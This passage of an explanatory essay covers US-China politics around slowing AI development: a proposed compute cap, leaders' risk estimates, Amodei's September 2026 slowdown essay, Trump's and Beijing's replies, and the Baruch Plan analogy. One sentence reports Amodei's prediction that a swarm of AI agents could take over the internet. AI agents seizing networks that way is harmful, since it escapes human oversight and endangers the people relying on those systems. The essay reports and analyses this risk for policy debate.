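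Finke bases his proposal on the assumption that governments see the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s, when President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. As evidence, he cites a statement signed by leading figures in AI from both countries. He also reasons that governments willing to negotiate such a limit would probably share this view. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how they would become willing to negotiate.

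### Who wanted to slow down in September 2026?

According to the essay on the prisoner's dilemma, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, have both put the risk of disaster from AI at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", which could be well below the threshold. The essay concludes that cooperation with China should be possible by the company leaders' own estimates. But presidents' beliefs matter more here because they sign the treaties.

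On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He did not ask for a complete halt. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that he proposed independent safety evaluators inside companies, coordination among developers and more international cooperation, and that Altman and Musk backed his call for caution.

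Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He gave no estimate of the risk, but his words fit a belief that the prize is large and the winner will keep it. Later that month, he and Xi agreed on an official dialogue, which commits neither country to slowing down. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as saying that the dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

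China objected to Amodei's essay for a different reason. He had written that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that Washington should keep restricting sales of advanced chips. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The ministry called for "open and inclusive" development. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China.

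None of these replies addressed whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries. The Chinese government acknowledges dangers from AI. Its minister of state security wrote in September that China should move faster to build a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, and Xi has mentioned loss of control over AI in a speech. But the government has not said publicly how likely it thinks loss of control is, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table it would choose.

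Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help with safety but also restricts its access to chips. The United States faced a similar objection in 1946 to its Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

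A cap on computing power could also fail if the US kept its chip restrictions, since China would have trouble even reaching the limit. If the US lifted them, China could catch up while the cap held American developers back. Dodge and Hochberg suspect that Beijing wants this outcome from arms control.
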